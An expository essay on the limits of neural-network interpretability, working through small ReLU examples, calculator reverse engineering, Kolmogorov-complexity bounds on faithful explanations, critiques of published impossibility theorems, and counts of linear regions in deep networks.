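# Why finite-parameter neural networks resist complete interpretation

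## What a trained network is and what a complete interpretation would be

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many copies of one simple operation. It takes in a list of numbers, which may stand for the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and puts out another list. The output also depends on a set of stored numbers called weights or parameters. Engineers start the weights at random values, and a training program then adjusts them over a very large number of examples until the outputs are good enough to use. After that the weights stay fixed. A finished network is a file of these numbers plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them.

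Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what such a network does and how. Researchers can inspect every number in a network, a level of access no neuroscientist has to a brain, but nobody can fully explain what a large network does. Whether a full explanation is possible depends a good deal on what counts as full, which is easier to see in a network small enough to work through on paper.

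### One forward pass by hand

A unit, or neuron, performs the repeated operation. As described in the teaching slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds another stored number (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. The simplest of these functions, and perhaps the most common, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), written max(z, 0), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, suppose a unit has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. On the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, its total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The term "weights" commonly includes the biases too.

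Now connect three units. The network below has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units (hidden because they sit between input and output) and one output unit, which does without a ReLU. All four weights from the inputs to the hidden units are 1. The hidden biases are 0 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. Those nine numbers are the whole network:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

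h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose the inputs are 0.9 and 0.8. The total at h₁ is 1.7 and the total at h₂ is 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither, and the output is 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3. One run of this kind from input to output is a forward pass. Here are some others:

| Inputs | Totals before ReLU | Activations h₁, h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
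| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7, 0.7 | 1.7, 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3, 2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | −3 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the activations differ because they depend on the input as well as the network.

In the first four rows, the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function exclusive or, and textbooks often use it as an example because no single unit of this kind can compute it. But "the network computes exclusive or" explains the output only for those four input pairs, not for 3 and 2.

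A little algebra gives a better description, which holds for every pair of input numbers. Both hidden units depend only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂. If s is below 0, both activations are 0 and so is the output. If s is between 0 and 1, only h₁ is positive and the output is s. If s is above 1, both are positive and the output is s − 2(s − 1), which is 2 − s. So the output stays at 0, rises to a peak of 1 when the inputs add up to 1, and then falls without limit.

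### From one unit to a language model

Large language models have the same ingredients in far greater numbers, with some additional kinds of connection between them. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a context, meaning the text so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice the model works with tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words; a 12-word German title in the book becomes 27 tokens. At the end of a forward pass, the network has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In the book's example, reduced to four possible next words, the context "So long and thanks for" gives *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* scores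 of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A program then picks a token, usually at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again.

Randomness enters a language model's output only when a token is drawn from the probabilities the model computes. The same weights, context and arithmetic always give the same probabilities, so we can speak of *the* function the model computes from contexts to probabilities. A new prompt changes the context, and therefore the activations, but not the weights.

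Real networks can be far larger than the nine-parameter example above. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Jurafsky and Martin put the largest models at many trillions.

Anyone who has the file can print the weights and record every activation while the model processes a prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but points out that the numbers neither explain the model nor let anybody work out how it will respond to a new prompt. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told the magazine that researchers are like gardeners, who can water a tomato plant and weed around it with no idea how it works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, likewise say that researchers have a complete description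 of their networks but do not grasp how the processing works.

We can find out how a model will respond to a new prompt by running it on that prompt. This suggests that people who complain that networks are opaque are asking for something that running the network does not provide.

### Four things "complete interpretation" can mean

The least demanding candidate for a complete interpretation is an exact description of the function, a rule that determines the output for every possible input. The weights, together with the code that runs them and the conventions for rounding, already provide one. If this were enough, every network would have a complete interpretation as soon as its developers published the weights.

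Someone might want instead to predict every output without running the network. The small example allows this. For the inputs 3 and 2, add them to get 5, take 5 from 2, and the answer is −3; neither hidden activation came into it. The saving is tiny in this case, and what counts as "without running the network" is bound to be a matter of degree, since any prediction takes some work. Still, the weights file on its own offers no saving at all. The only way it gives of getting an output is to carry out the multiplications. (A table with every input and its output would also do for prediction, if anyone could write the table.)

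Someone might instead want an account short enough for a person to hold in mind. Llama's weights file is far too long for that, since reading its 405 billion numbers at one per second, without sleep, would take nearly 13,000 years. A person can easily memorise the nine numbers of the small network, but would still need algebra that isn't in the file to learn that the output peaks at 1.

There is also the guarantee, a proof that a stated property holds on all inputs. For the small network, one such property is that the output never exceeds 1. This follows from the three cases above, but no number of extra rows in the table could have proved it. For a language model, the property might be that no context raises the probability of a certain password above one in a million. The weights determine whether this is true, but nobody can tell by reading them, and each test run covers only one context.

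It is possible to have one of these four without another. The giant table would allow prediction but is far too long to serve as a short account. Softmax produces probabilities that add up to 1 for any context and any weights, so we have that guarantee for every language model that ends in a softmax, even if we know nothing else about the model. An argument that rules out one of the four may therefore not rule out the others, and achieving one may not help with another.

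In the strict sense, a complete interpretation is an account of a network that is short enough for people to follow and correct about the network's behaviour on every input. The three-case description of the small network qualifies. An explanation is faithful on a stated set of inputs if it agrees with what the network computes on them. "Exclusive or" is faithful on the four inputs made of zeros and ones but not on all inputs, so it is not a complete interpretation.

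### Variety and size in a pocket calculator

A trained network is a finite file with an endless range of behaviour. Its *physical complexity* is the amount of information needed to specify the stored weights and the code that runs them. Its *operational complexity* is the variety of what it does across inputs, lengths of run and settings of use. This distinction helps in assessing the argument that no one could ever explain a network because it can respond to more inputs than anyone could list. Both kinds of complexity also apply to other machines, such as a pocket calculator.

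In the mid-1970s, Texas Instruments made a family of calculator chips called the TMS0800 series. *Simulating a TI calculator with crazy 11-bit opcodes* examines one in detail. The calculator's entire program is 320 instructions of 11 bits each, or 3,520 bits, which is about as much information as 440 characters of plain text. IEEE Spectrum's *this classic calculator was literally reverse engineered from the bare metal* also gives 3,520 bits for the memory of this chip family. The calculator's physical complexity is this program plus a description of the circuit that carries it out. Even at one bit per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B's file would hold more than a hundred million times as many bits as the calculator's memory.

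The calculator's operational complexity is far greater. Two whole numbers of up to seven digits can be added in 10¹⁴ different combinations, and entering one per second would take about three million years. Subtraction, multiplication, division and decimals add more cases. What a key does also depends on the keys pressed before it. For example, after "3 × 6 =", pressing "9 =" gives 54, because the chip has stored the earlier "× 6". There is no limit to how long a sequence of key presses can be.

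Still, the machine can be understood. The chip can add and subtract eleven-digit numbers, digit by digit, but has no instruction for multiplying, so the program multiplies by repeated addition, much as children learn to do on paper. To multiply 14 by 23, it adds 14 twice to get 28, shifts one place to get 280, and adds 14 three more times to get 322. The same steps work for every other pair of numbers, including pairs no one has ever entered, and a person who knows them can explain why the answers are right. That person can also predict the calculator's answer using any method of multiplying, provided the numbers fit in the machine.

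A complete interpretation of this calculator has to include more than "It does arithmetic". It also has to include the stored "× 6" and behaviour such as locking up after a division by zero or an overflow until the user presses Clear. It can include all this because it describes the calculator's program. The patent prints that program in full, and *Simulating a TI calculator* adds extensive comments to it.

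The calculator may seem an unfair example, because the engineers who wrote its program had an explanation before the chip existed. A second calculator on the same type of chip partly answers this objection. In 1974 the British firm Sinclair Radionics replaced the contents of the 320-instruction memory with a program for sines, logarithms and other scientific functions, which Texas Instruments' own engineers had thought impossible. The new program fit these functions into the memory by using slow and inaccurate methods, so knowing what a sine is would not be enough to predict the last digits on the display. How the program worked remained a mystery for decades, until *Reversing Sinclair's amazing 1974 calculator hack* recovered its exact algorithms by reverse engineering. An explanation can therefore be recovered from stored bits. The two calculators also show that the size of a memory does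 not determine what a machine does with it, since both had 3,520 bits but worked quite differently.

In the Sinclair case, the mathematician Nigel Searle had devised the algorithms with Clive Sinclair, so reverse engineering had something compact to find. A training program, by contrast, only moves the weights towards better outputs, and the result need not follow a rule that a person could state. The number of units may also matter. Alan Turing remarked in 1948 that machines of this type "can behave in a very complicated manner" when they have many units, a line that Jurafsky and Martin (2020) quote at the head of an earlier draft chapter on neural networks. In large models, single units often help represent several properties of the input at once. This is called superposition, and it might make any rule there might be harder to find.

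So the argument from variety is invalid, since the calculator satisfies its premise but not its conclusion. To apply to neural networks, the argument needs the further premise that no short rule covers the variety. That premise is about how far the network's behavior can be compressed, and counting the possible inputs does not establish it.

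## How much the weights contain and how short a faithful account can be

In the 1960s, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov introduced an exact measure of how compressible a function is. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f correctly on every input. K(f) can be very low even when f has infinitely many inputs. For example, a program that doubles any whole number takes only a few characters of code.

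Switching programming languages changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes first, and the interpreter has the same length whatever program follows it. That amount would be much larger than K(f) for the nine-number network of the last section, but it hardly matters for a function that takes billions of bits to specify.

### An upper limit from the size of the file

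A network's weights, together with the code that runs them, are a program for the network's function. If there are N weights of b bits each and the code takes c bits, then

K(f) ≤ Nb + c

For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, Nb is 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. Even a megabyte of code would add less than a ten-thousandth to that. So about 16 gigabytes are enough to specify what the model does on every possible context.

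The weights file is tiny compared with the variety of the model's behaviour. If the model has a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, there are 2⁵¹ possible three-token contexts, or about two million billion. A table with one yes-or-no answer for each context would take about 17,600 times as many bits as the weights file. The file is already a highly compressed account of the model's behaviour, and K(f) cannot exceed the physical complexity, however great the operational complexity.

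K(f) may also be much smaller than the file size. Suppose someone adds a million hidden units to the nine-number network and gives them all output weights of zero. The file grows by several megabytes, but the function and its three-case description stay the same.

No algorithm can calculate K(f) for every function f. Writing a shorter program for f proves that K(f) is at most that program's length, but repeated failures to shorten a network would not prove that it is incompressible.

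### Why the weights need a fixed precision

The upper limit depends on b being finite. Theorists often treat weights as exact real numbers with infinitely many digits, in which case even one weight can contain unlimited information.

A single real-valued weight can store a dataset of any size if it has enough digits. For example, the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 can be stored as the binary fraction 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal. Repeatedly doubling the number recovers them. If the result is at least 1, the next bit is 1, and 1 is subtracted before the next doubling. Otherwise the bit is 0. Doubling 0.6875 gives 1.375, so the first bit is 1 and 0.375 is left. Doubling 0.375 gives 0.75, so the second bit is 0. The next two doublings give 1.5 and 1, so the last two bits are both 1. Knowing that a network has finitely many parameters therefore puts no limit on K(f) if those parameters are real numbers.

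Musat (2026) points out in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-valued weights can store infinite information, which makes networks that have them more powerful than any ordinary computer. This is impossible on actual hardware, where a 16-bit weight, for example, has at most 65,536 possible values.

Musat works out what fixed precision implies for looped networks, which apply the same block of weights repeatedly and have a memory that can grow. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step, up to a fixed maximum. One can describe such a network by listing its non-zero weights and their positions. With k non-zero weights, each position takes about log₂ k bits, so the whole list takes roughly k log₂ k bits. The list can omit the activations, even though Musat lets them be exact, because the program recomputes them from the weights and the input.

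Conversely, a program of K bits fits into a looped network with about K / log₂ K non-zero weights of the smallest size, because the pattern of zero and non-zero weights can encode the program. As K(f) grows, the smallest possible sum of the weights' absolute values, counted in steps, among all looped networks that compute f approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f), in the sense that their ratio approaches 1. If K(f) is a billion bits, K(f) / log₂ K(f) is about 33 million. A looped network can therefore use its weights very efficiently, but the theorem is about the best network for a function, which a training program may not find.

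### How much training puts into a weight

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a trained model's weights hold. They trained small models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can learn to predict them only by memorising them.

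The measurement relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns a sequence probability p, anyone with the model can encode the sequence in about −log₂ p bits, using a standard coding method. A sequence with probability 1/1,024, for example, takes about 10 bits. If training shortens the encoding of one sequence from 704 bits to 100, the model holds 604 bits about it. The team added up these reductions over a whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets until the total stopped growing.

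Morris and colleagues found that the amount their language models memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models of different shapes averaged 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 bits with 32-bit weights, so doubling the file size raised capacity by only 9%. One model with 6.86 million 16-bit weights held 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had earlier used another method and estimated about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on capacity, since training may miss solutions that store more.

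For these particular models, which memorized random data, the result also puts a lower limit on K(f), and therefore on the length of any faithful account. A program for f, together with the short codes, reproduces the whole random dataset. Almost no random dataset has a description much shorter than itself, so the program for f has to contain the information missing from the short codes, which is about 3.5 bits per parameter.

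The situation is less clear for a language model trained on real text. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter held for a model with 8 billion parameters, its capacity would be 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is a large extrapolation, since the models in the random-token experiment had at most 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if it used all its capacity for memorising, it would have only one bit for every 520 tokens. When the team repeated the experiment with real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With larger datasets, they memorised less about each passage and started to learn patterns that hold across many of them. The experiment does not show how compressible those patterns are.

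An exact account of a model may need many more bits than a good approximate one, so we can't infer that K(f) is 3.6 bits per parameter. The other bits of a 16-bit weight still affect the model's probabilities, perhaps only in the later decimal places, and an exact account has to reproduce those too. Morris and colleagues note that engineers have cut language models to fewer than 2 bits per parameter while keeping much of their usefulness, but a model reduced in this way computes a slightly different function.

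### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

For a model trained on real data, a lower limit on K(f) needs a different basis, and Lillicrap and Kording look for one in the complexity of the task. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ possible games, and nobody knows a compact way of judging a position. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, mostly without success, and any small set of rules leaves out much useful knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording infer that a network that plays Go well reflects the game's complexity. They expect a network that performs many tasks at a human level to be even harder to compress.

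The number of possible games is not evidence for this, just as the number of possible sums was not evidence that the calculator was incomprehensible. Go has low Kolmogorov complexity, a measure that ignores running time. Its rules fit on about a page, and a short program could play perfectly, given enough time, by trying every continuation to the end of the game and picking the best move. A trained Go network makes its own mistakes, and a program for its function has to reproduce them. That could take many bits, but we can't work out how many from the game alone.

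Lillicrap and Kording's argument from everyday knowledge is more convincing. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. None of this follows from a simpler principle, so a model can only get this information from the world. People know something like this about each of roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people also know more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

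They also report that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are hard to compress below about 100,000 parameters, and that people can't make sense of even the compressed versions. This figure reflects what engineers had achieved by 2019 and isn't a lower limit on K(f).

### Rao's theorems

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to prove a limit on how short a faithful account can be. He defines an explanation of a function f as a simpler function g that approximates it. His complexity gap theorem is that if K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes g, is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g differs from f on at least one input. The proof is that if g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g).

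This is correct, but it adds little to the definition of K(f). It holds for tic-tac-toe and the nine-number network as well as for a language model. It gives no reason to think that K(f) is large for any of them, and it allows g to be wrong on only one input. Rao also writes that no representation simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly. This is true only if "the model itself" means the shortest program for its function, since the small network with a million idle units has a perfect explanation far shorter than its file.

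Rao makes the stronger claim that a simpler g must also have some error on average over the inputs that occur in use. This is false when some inputs have probability zero. Suppose f takes a 21-bit input. It outputs 0 if the first bit is 0, and otherwise looks up the other 20 bits in a random table with 1,048,576 one-bit entries. Then K(f) is about a million bits. But if the first bit is always 0 in use, a function that always outputs 0 is never wrong there, and its program is only a few characters long.

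In his proof, Rao replaces f with a simpler function that agrees with it on all the inputs that occur. He then argues that the simpler function plus a list of corrections would describe f in fewer than K(f) bits, which is impossible. But the corrections also take up bits, about a million in this example. The claim holds for worst-case error, where every input counts, but not for expected error.

The difference matters for language models because people will only ever enter a tiny fraction of the possible contexts. An account could be much simpler than the network and still be faithful on every context that occurs. But it would not support a guarantee such as the one about the password, because an attacker might search for contexts that the account gets wrong.

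Rao's theorem about random functions is also too strong. It concerns a function that assigns 0 or 1 at random to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits. Rao claims that, almost certainly, every explanation of up to nearly 2ⁿ bits, or nearly one bit per input, is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation can copy 60% of the function's table and, for the other 40% of inputs, always give whichever output is more common among them. This explanation takes only about 0.6 bits per input and is wrong on at most half of the 40%, or 20% of all inputs.

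The mistake is in comparing two very large numbers. Any one explanation has a probability of at most e^(−2ⁿ/8), or about 2^(−0.18 × 2ⁿ), of agreeing with f on at least three-quarters of the inputs. Rao multiplies this probability by the number of explanations of k bits or fewer, which is up to about 2ᵏ⁺¹. The product is small only when k is below about 0.18 × 2ⁿ. When k is close to 2ⁿ, the product is far greater than 1, so it proves nothing about the probability.

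The right value comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. To reproduce random bits with a fraction D of them wrong, the number of bits needed per input is

R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

For D = 0.25 this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.311, or about 0.19. No method can do better on a long random table, and good codes can get arbitrarily close to it.

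A random function has no short explanation even at 0.19 bits per input, because each extra bit of input doubles the number of inputs. But large networks don't compute random functions. For a random yes-or-no function on the three-token contexts above, an account that was right three-quarters of the time would need about 3,300 times as many bits as the 16-gigabyte weights file, so the network's behavior on those contexts must be far more regular than a random function.

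Rao also gives the number of inputs as a reason to expect long explanations. His method applies to any function whose outputs at two points never differ by more than the distance between those points. It divides the space of inputs into small cubes and records the output at the centre of each. If every input is between 0 and 1, keeping the error to at most 0.1 takes 64 cubes for two inputs and about a trillion for ten. The method works for every such function, but a particular function may need a much shorter explanation. The function that always outputs 0 needs no cubes, however many inputs it has, and is a counterexample to Rao's lower bound, which he states for every function in the class.

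### What good performance requires

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, derive a lower limit from how well a system performs. Let x be a question, y the right answer and Q(y|x) the probability that the system gives this answer. They call an explanation of the system's behaviour on x completely faithful if a fixed program can compute from it the probability of every possible answer, as accurately as anyone wants. Writing |e| for the number of characters in the explanation, they prove that

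−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The terms mean the following:

- −log₂ Q(y|x) measures how badly the system does on the question. It is 0 if the system always gives the right answer, and 10 bits if it does so once in 1,024 attempts.
- L|e| is the length of the explanation in bits. L is the largest number of bits that any character takes, which is 7 for plain English text in the ASCII code.
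- 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) is the cost of marking where the explanation ends. For an explanation of a million bits, it is about 40 bits.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x. It is a version of Kolmogorov complexity for a single answer instead of a whole function.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the question or the answer.

The proof uses the same link between prediction and compression as the memorisation experiment. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can compute the system's probabilities, and so can encode the right answer y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. Together, the explanation and the encoded answer amount to a program that prints y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

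Suzuki and Wang then average over the questions and answers that occur in use, and arrive at what they call a quadrilemma. A complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. Complex answers make the right-hand side large and good performance makes the first term small, so the explanation has to be long.

Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. Someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute, a typical speed for non-fiction, would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the 128 billion bits of the weights file would take 32 years. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. They conclude that researchers should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They also think AI governance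 should assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

The inequality is sound, but it requires a much shorter explanation than this conclusion suggests. C(y|x) is at most the length of the answer plus a constant, since a program can contain the answer and print it. For an answer of 200 ASCII characters, or 1,400 bits, the inequality can therefore require no more than 1,400 bits of explanation, up to the constant. Averaging over many questions doesn't help, because the average of C(y|x) is at most the average length of an answer plus the same constant. Suzuki and Wang point out that the bound also applies to a single explanation that covers every question. But they consider one answer at a time, so the bound only requires this explanation to be long enough for the answer with the largest C(y|x).

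Even a very long answer may require only a short explanation. If a system prints the results of a million coin flips, C(y|x) is about a million bits, but so is −log₂ Q(y|x), and "it flips a fair coin a million times" is a faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang point out that if entropy, the average unpredictability of the answers, replaced C(y|x) in the averaged inequality, the inequality would place no restriction on the explanation. The explanation has to be long only when the answers are complex and the system gives them reliably. Their example is a system that always gives the same long, patternless string, which it could only have memorized.

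### A million facts at once

A much stronger limit follows if one explanation has to cover many questions together. Suppose there are m questions, x₁ to xₘ, with right answers y₁ to yₘ, and the system answers each in a fresh context. The probability that it gets all of them right is then the product of the separate probabilities, so the −log₂ terms add up. Let E be the length in bits of an explanation that covers all the questions. If we treat the list of questions as one long question and the list of answers as one long answer, the same proof gives

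Σ −log₂ Q(yᵢ|xᵢ) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₘ) + c

with a slightly different constant. The right-hand side can now grow with the number of questions.

Suppose the questions ask for the membership numbers of a million people, each a random 20-bit number. The answers total 20 million bits. Fewer than one in a million such lists can be shortened by more than 20 bits, because there are too few short programs. If the system gives each right number with probability 0.9, the −log₂ terms are 0.15 bits each, or about 152,000 bits in total. That leaves at least 19.8 million bits for the explanation, or about 2.5 megabytes. A person could read it in just under two days without stopping, but it has 85 times as many bits as the record for reciting pi from memory.

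This limit also applies to approximate accounts. The proof uses only the probabilities computed from the account, so an approximate account that predicts the same answers equally well needs just as many bits. An account that leaves out half of the members can be half as long. Giving up complete faithfulness, as Suzuki and Wang recommend, therefore shortens the account only if some of the complex answers are no longer predicted.

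Nobody can compute the right-hand side for the questions people actually ask a language model. Suzuki and Wang accept this, and add that the quadrilemma would not be a problem if a short program could do the task well. They doubt that one exists, because text generation did not work well before large language models. That is a reasonable guess but not a proof. Still, a model that can give many dates, names and titles must contain some information of the membership-number kind. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters could hold about 1.4 billion 20-bit facts, though we don't know how much of that capacity such facts use.

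### Treating the facts as data

A network that reliably gives a million arbitrary facts has no complete interpretation in the strict sense, because any account of it that is right on every input is too long for a person to follow as a whole. The same is true of a telephone directory, yet a directory is easy to understand. Someone who knows that the names are in alphabetical order, with a number beside each, can find any number and explain why it is the right one. This explanation covers the lookup method and leaves the facts in the directory. The full description still has as many bits as the inequality requires, but a person only needs to keep the lookup method in mind.

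Lillicrap and Kording suggest a similar division for brains. They write that if a brain turns out to be incompressible, we can at best divide our description of it into compact principles and incompressible data. They count the rules of learning among the principles and what the learner was exposed to as the data. The division in this section is within the finished network, between its procedures and the facts it has stored.

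This reply needs some restriction. Otherwise, someone could call the entire weights file "data" and the code that runs it "the procedure". Any network would then have a faithful account with a procedure of perhaps a few hundred lines, but that account would be the same exact description that developers already provide when they publish the weights.

Unlike weights, each entry in the directory is something a person can read on its own. The question determines which entry to look at, and changing one entry affects no other answer. Even in the nine-number network, changing the second hidden bias from −1 to −2 changes the output for every pair of inputs that adds up to more than 1.

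A faithful account therefore still needs a short description of how the network gets from a question to the right entry, however the user words the question, and of what happens when there is no entry. It also needs a short description of everything the network does besides looking things up, such as putting a sentence together or combining two facts. If these descriptions have so many exceptions that the exceptions need their own table, and each one needs its own explanation, then calling them data does not make the account shorter.

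The upper limit set by the size of the weights file gives some reason to expect regularity here. A million members make about 500 billion pairs, and a user could ask which member of any pair has the higher number. Storing one bit per pair would take about four times as many bits as the 16-gigabyte file holds, so a network of that size that answers all these questions correctly must use a more compact method. It might look up both numbers and compare them, which would be easy to explain. But a compact method can also be obscure. Sinclair's calculator program took up only 3,520 bits and remained a mystery for decades.

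## How one pass through a network covers more cases than anyone can list

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, because each token multiplies the number of possibilities by 10⁵. A table that records whether "the" is the most probable next token after each prompt would have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ bits. Like the table for three-token contexts in the last section, it would be far larger than the file of weights that determine its entries, since a trillion 16-bit weights hold only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

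The entries therefore can't be independent of one another. A network with only two bits of weights has four possible settings, so on three prompts it can produce at most four of the eight possible patterns of yes and no. Similarly, a trillion 16-bit weights hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so nobody could freely choose the yes-or-no answers to more than that many prompts. Choosing that many would use up every bit, and those choices would determine the answers to all the other prompts.

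So the network has to use the same weights for enormous numbers of prompts, and its behaviour must have some structure. We can't learn from counting what that structure is or whether people could understand it. For ReLU networks, though, we can say exactly which inputs share a formula.

### One formula for each pattern of active units

A ReLU unit is active if it passes on its total and inactive if it passes on zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear formula, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

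*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network's function is linear. The three cases in the description of the nine-number network are its linear regions, and the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1 separate them.

A network with N hidden units has 2ᴺ patterns of active and inactive units, so it has at most 2ᴺ linear regions. Usually the geometry allows fewer. In the nine-number network, for example, h₂ can never be active while h₁ is inactive. If a network has one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

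C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. For 10 units and 2 inputs, this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, although there are 1,024 patterns.

We can check the 56 by drawing lines on a sheet of paper. With two inputs, each unit switches between active and inactive along a straight line. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the second line splits at most two regions, the third at most three, and the tenth at most ten. Each split adds one region. The blank sheet starts as one region, so ten lines divide it into at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions.

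Extra layers can raise the number much faster. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to a fold in the space of inputs. If a layer gives several different inputs the same activations, whatever the later layers do with those activations happens for all of these inputs. Someone who folds a sheet of paper and cuts one hole through it likewise gets several holes. For L layers of n units each, with n at least as large as d, Montúfar and colleagues construct weights that give at least

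⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)]

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. With 2 inputs and 10 units per layer, each extra layer multiplies the number by 5², or 25. Two layers can have 1,400 regions and three layers 35,000. A single layer with the same 30 units can have no more than 466.

### A million pieces and one sentence

The effect of folding is easiest to see with one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, builds a function called the tent map from two ReLU units. For inputs between 0 and 1, it is

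T(x) = 2·max(x, 0) − 4·max(x − ½, 0)

For x up to ½, the second unit is inactive and T(x) = 2x. For x beyond ½, T(x) = 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x. So the graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like a tent.

The output is also between 0 and 1, so it can be the input to another copy of the same two units. For example, T(0.3) = 0.6, T(0.6) = 0.8 and T(0.8) = 0.4. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete tent. It traces another as x goes from ½ to 1. Two copies therefore give four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number.

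Twenty copies use 40 hidden units and give 1,048,576 pieces, each with its own linear formula. Reading them out at one per second would take 12 days. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,048,575 units to compute the same function, because each unit can add only one corner to the graph. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used repeated sawtooth functions of this kind to prove that deep networks can need far fewer units than shallow ones.

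Still, one sentence explains all the pieces: the output comes from doubling the input, subtracting the result from 2 if it is more than 1, and doing this twenty times in all. The output can also be computed in one step, as 1,048,576 times the distance from the input to the nearest multiple of 1/524,288. For an input of 0.3, both methods give 0.8. For inputs between 0 and 1, either description is a complete interpretation in the strict sense.

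As with the calculator, the number of cases does not measure how hard a network is to explain. A network with a thousand pieces and no rule connecting them would be harder to explain than the tent network with its million pieces, because an exact account would have to describe each piece separately.

### How many regions networks have in practice

The copies in the tent network have to be carefully coordinated. In the last copy, the unit with the threshold at ½ has to switch on or off 524,288 times as x goes from 0 to 1. As *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) points out, the extra pieces disappear if each tent is only half as high. The second copy then never receives an input above ½, so its second unit never becomes active, and adding more copies still produces only one low tent.

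Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that such coordination is rare. They proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, which ordinary random starting weights satisfy, the average density of regions has an upper limit that does not grow exponentially with depth. Their argument and experiments suggest that a network with N units and d inputs has about Nᵈ/d! regions on average when N is much larger than d, regardless of the number of layers. For three layers of 32 units and two inputs, this is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The folding construction shows that other weights would give the same network more than 34 million regions.

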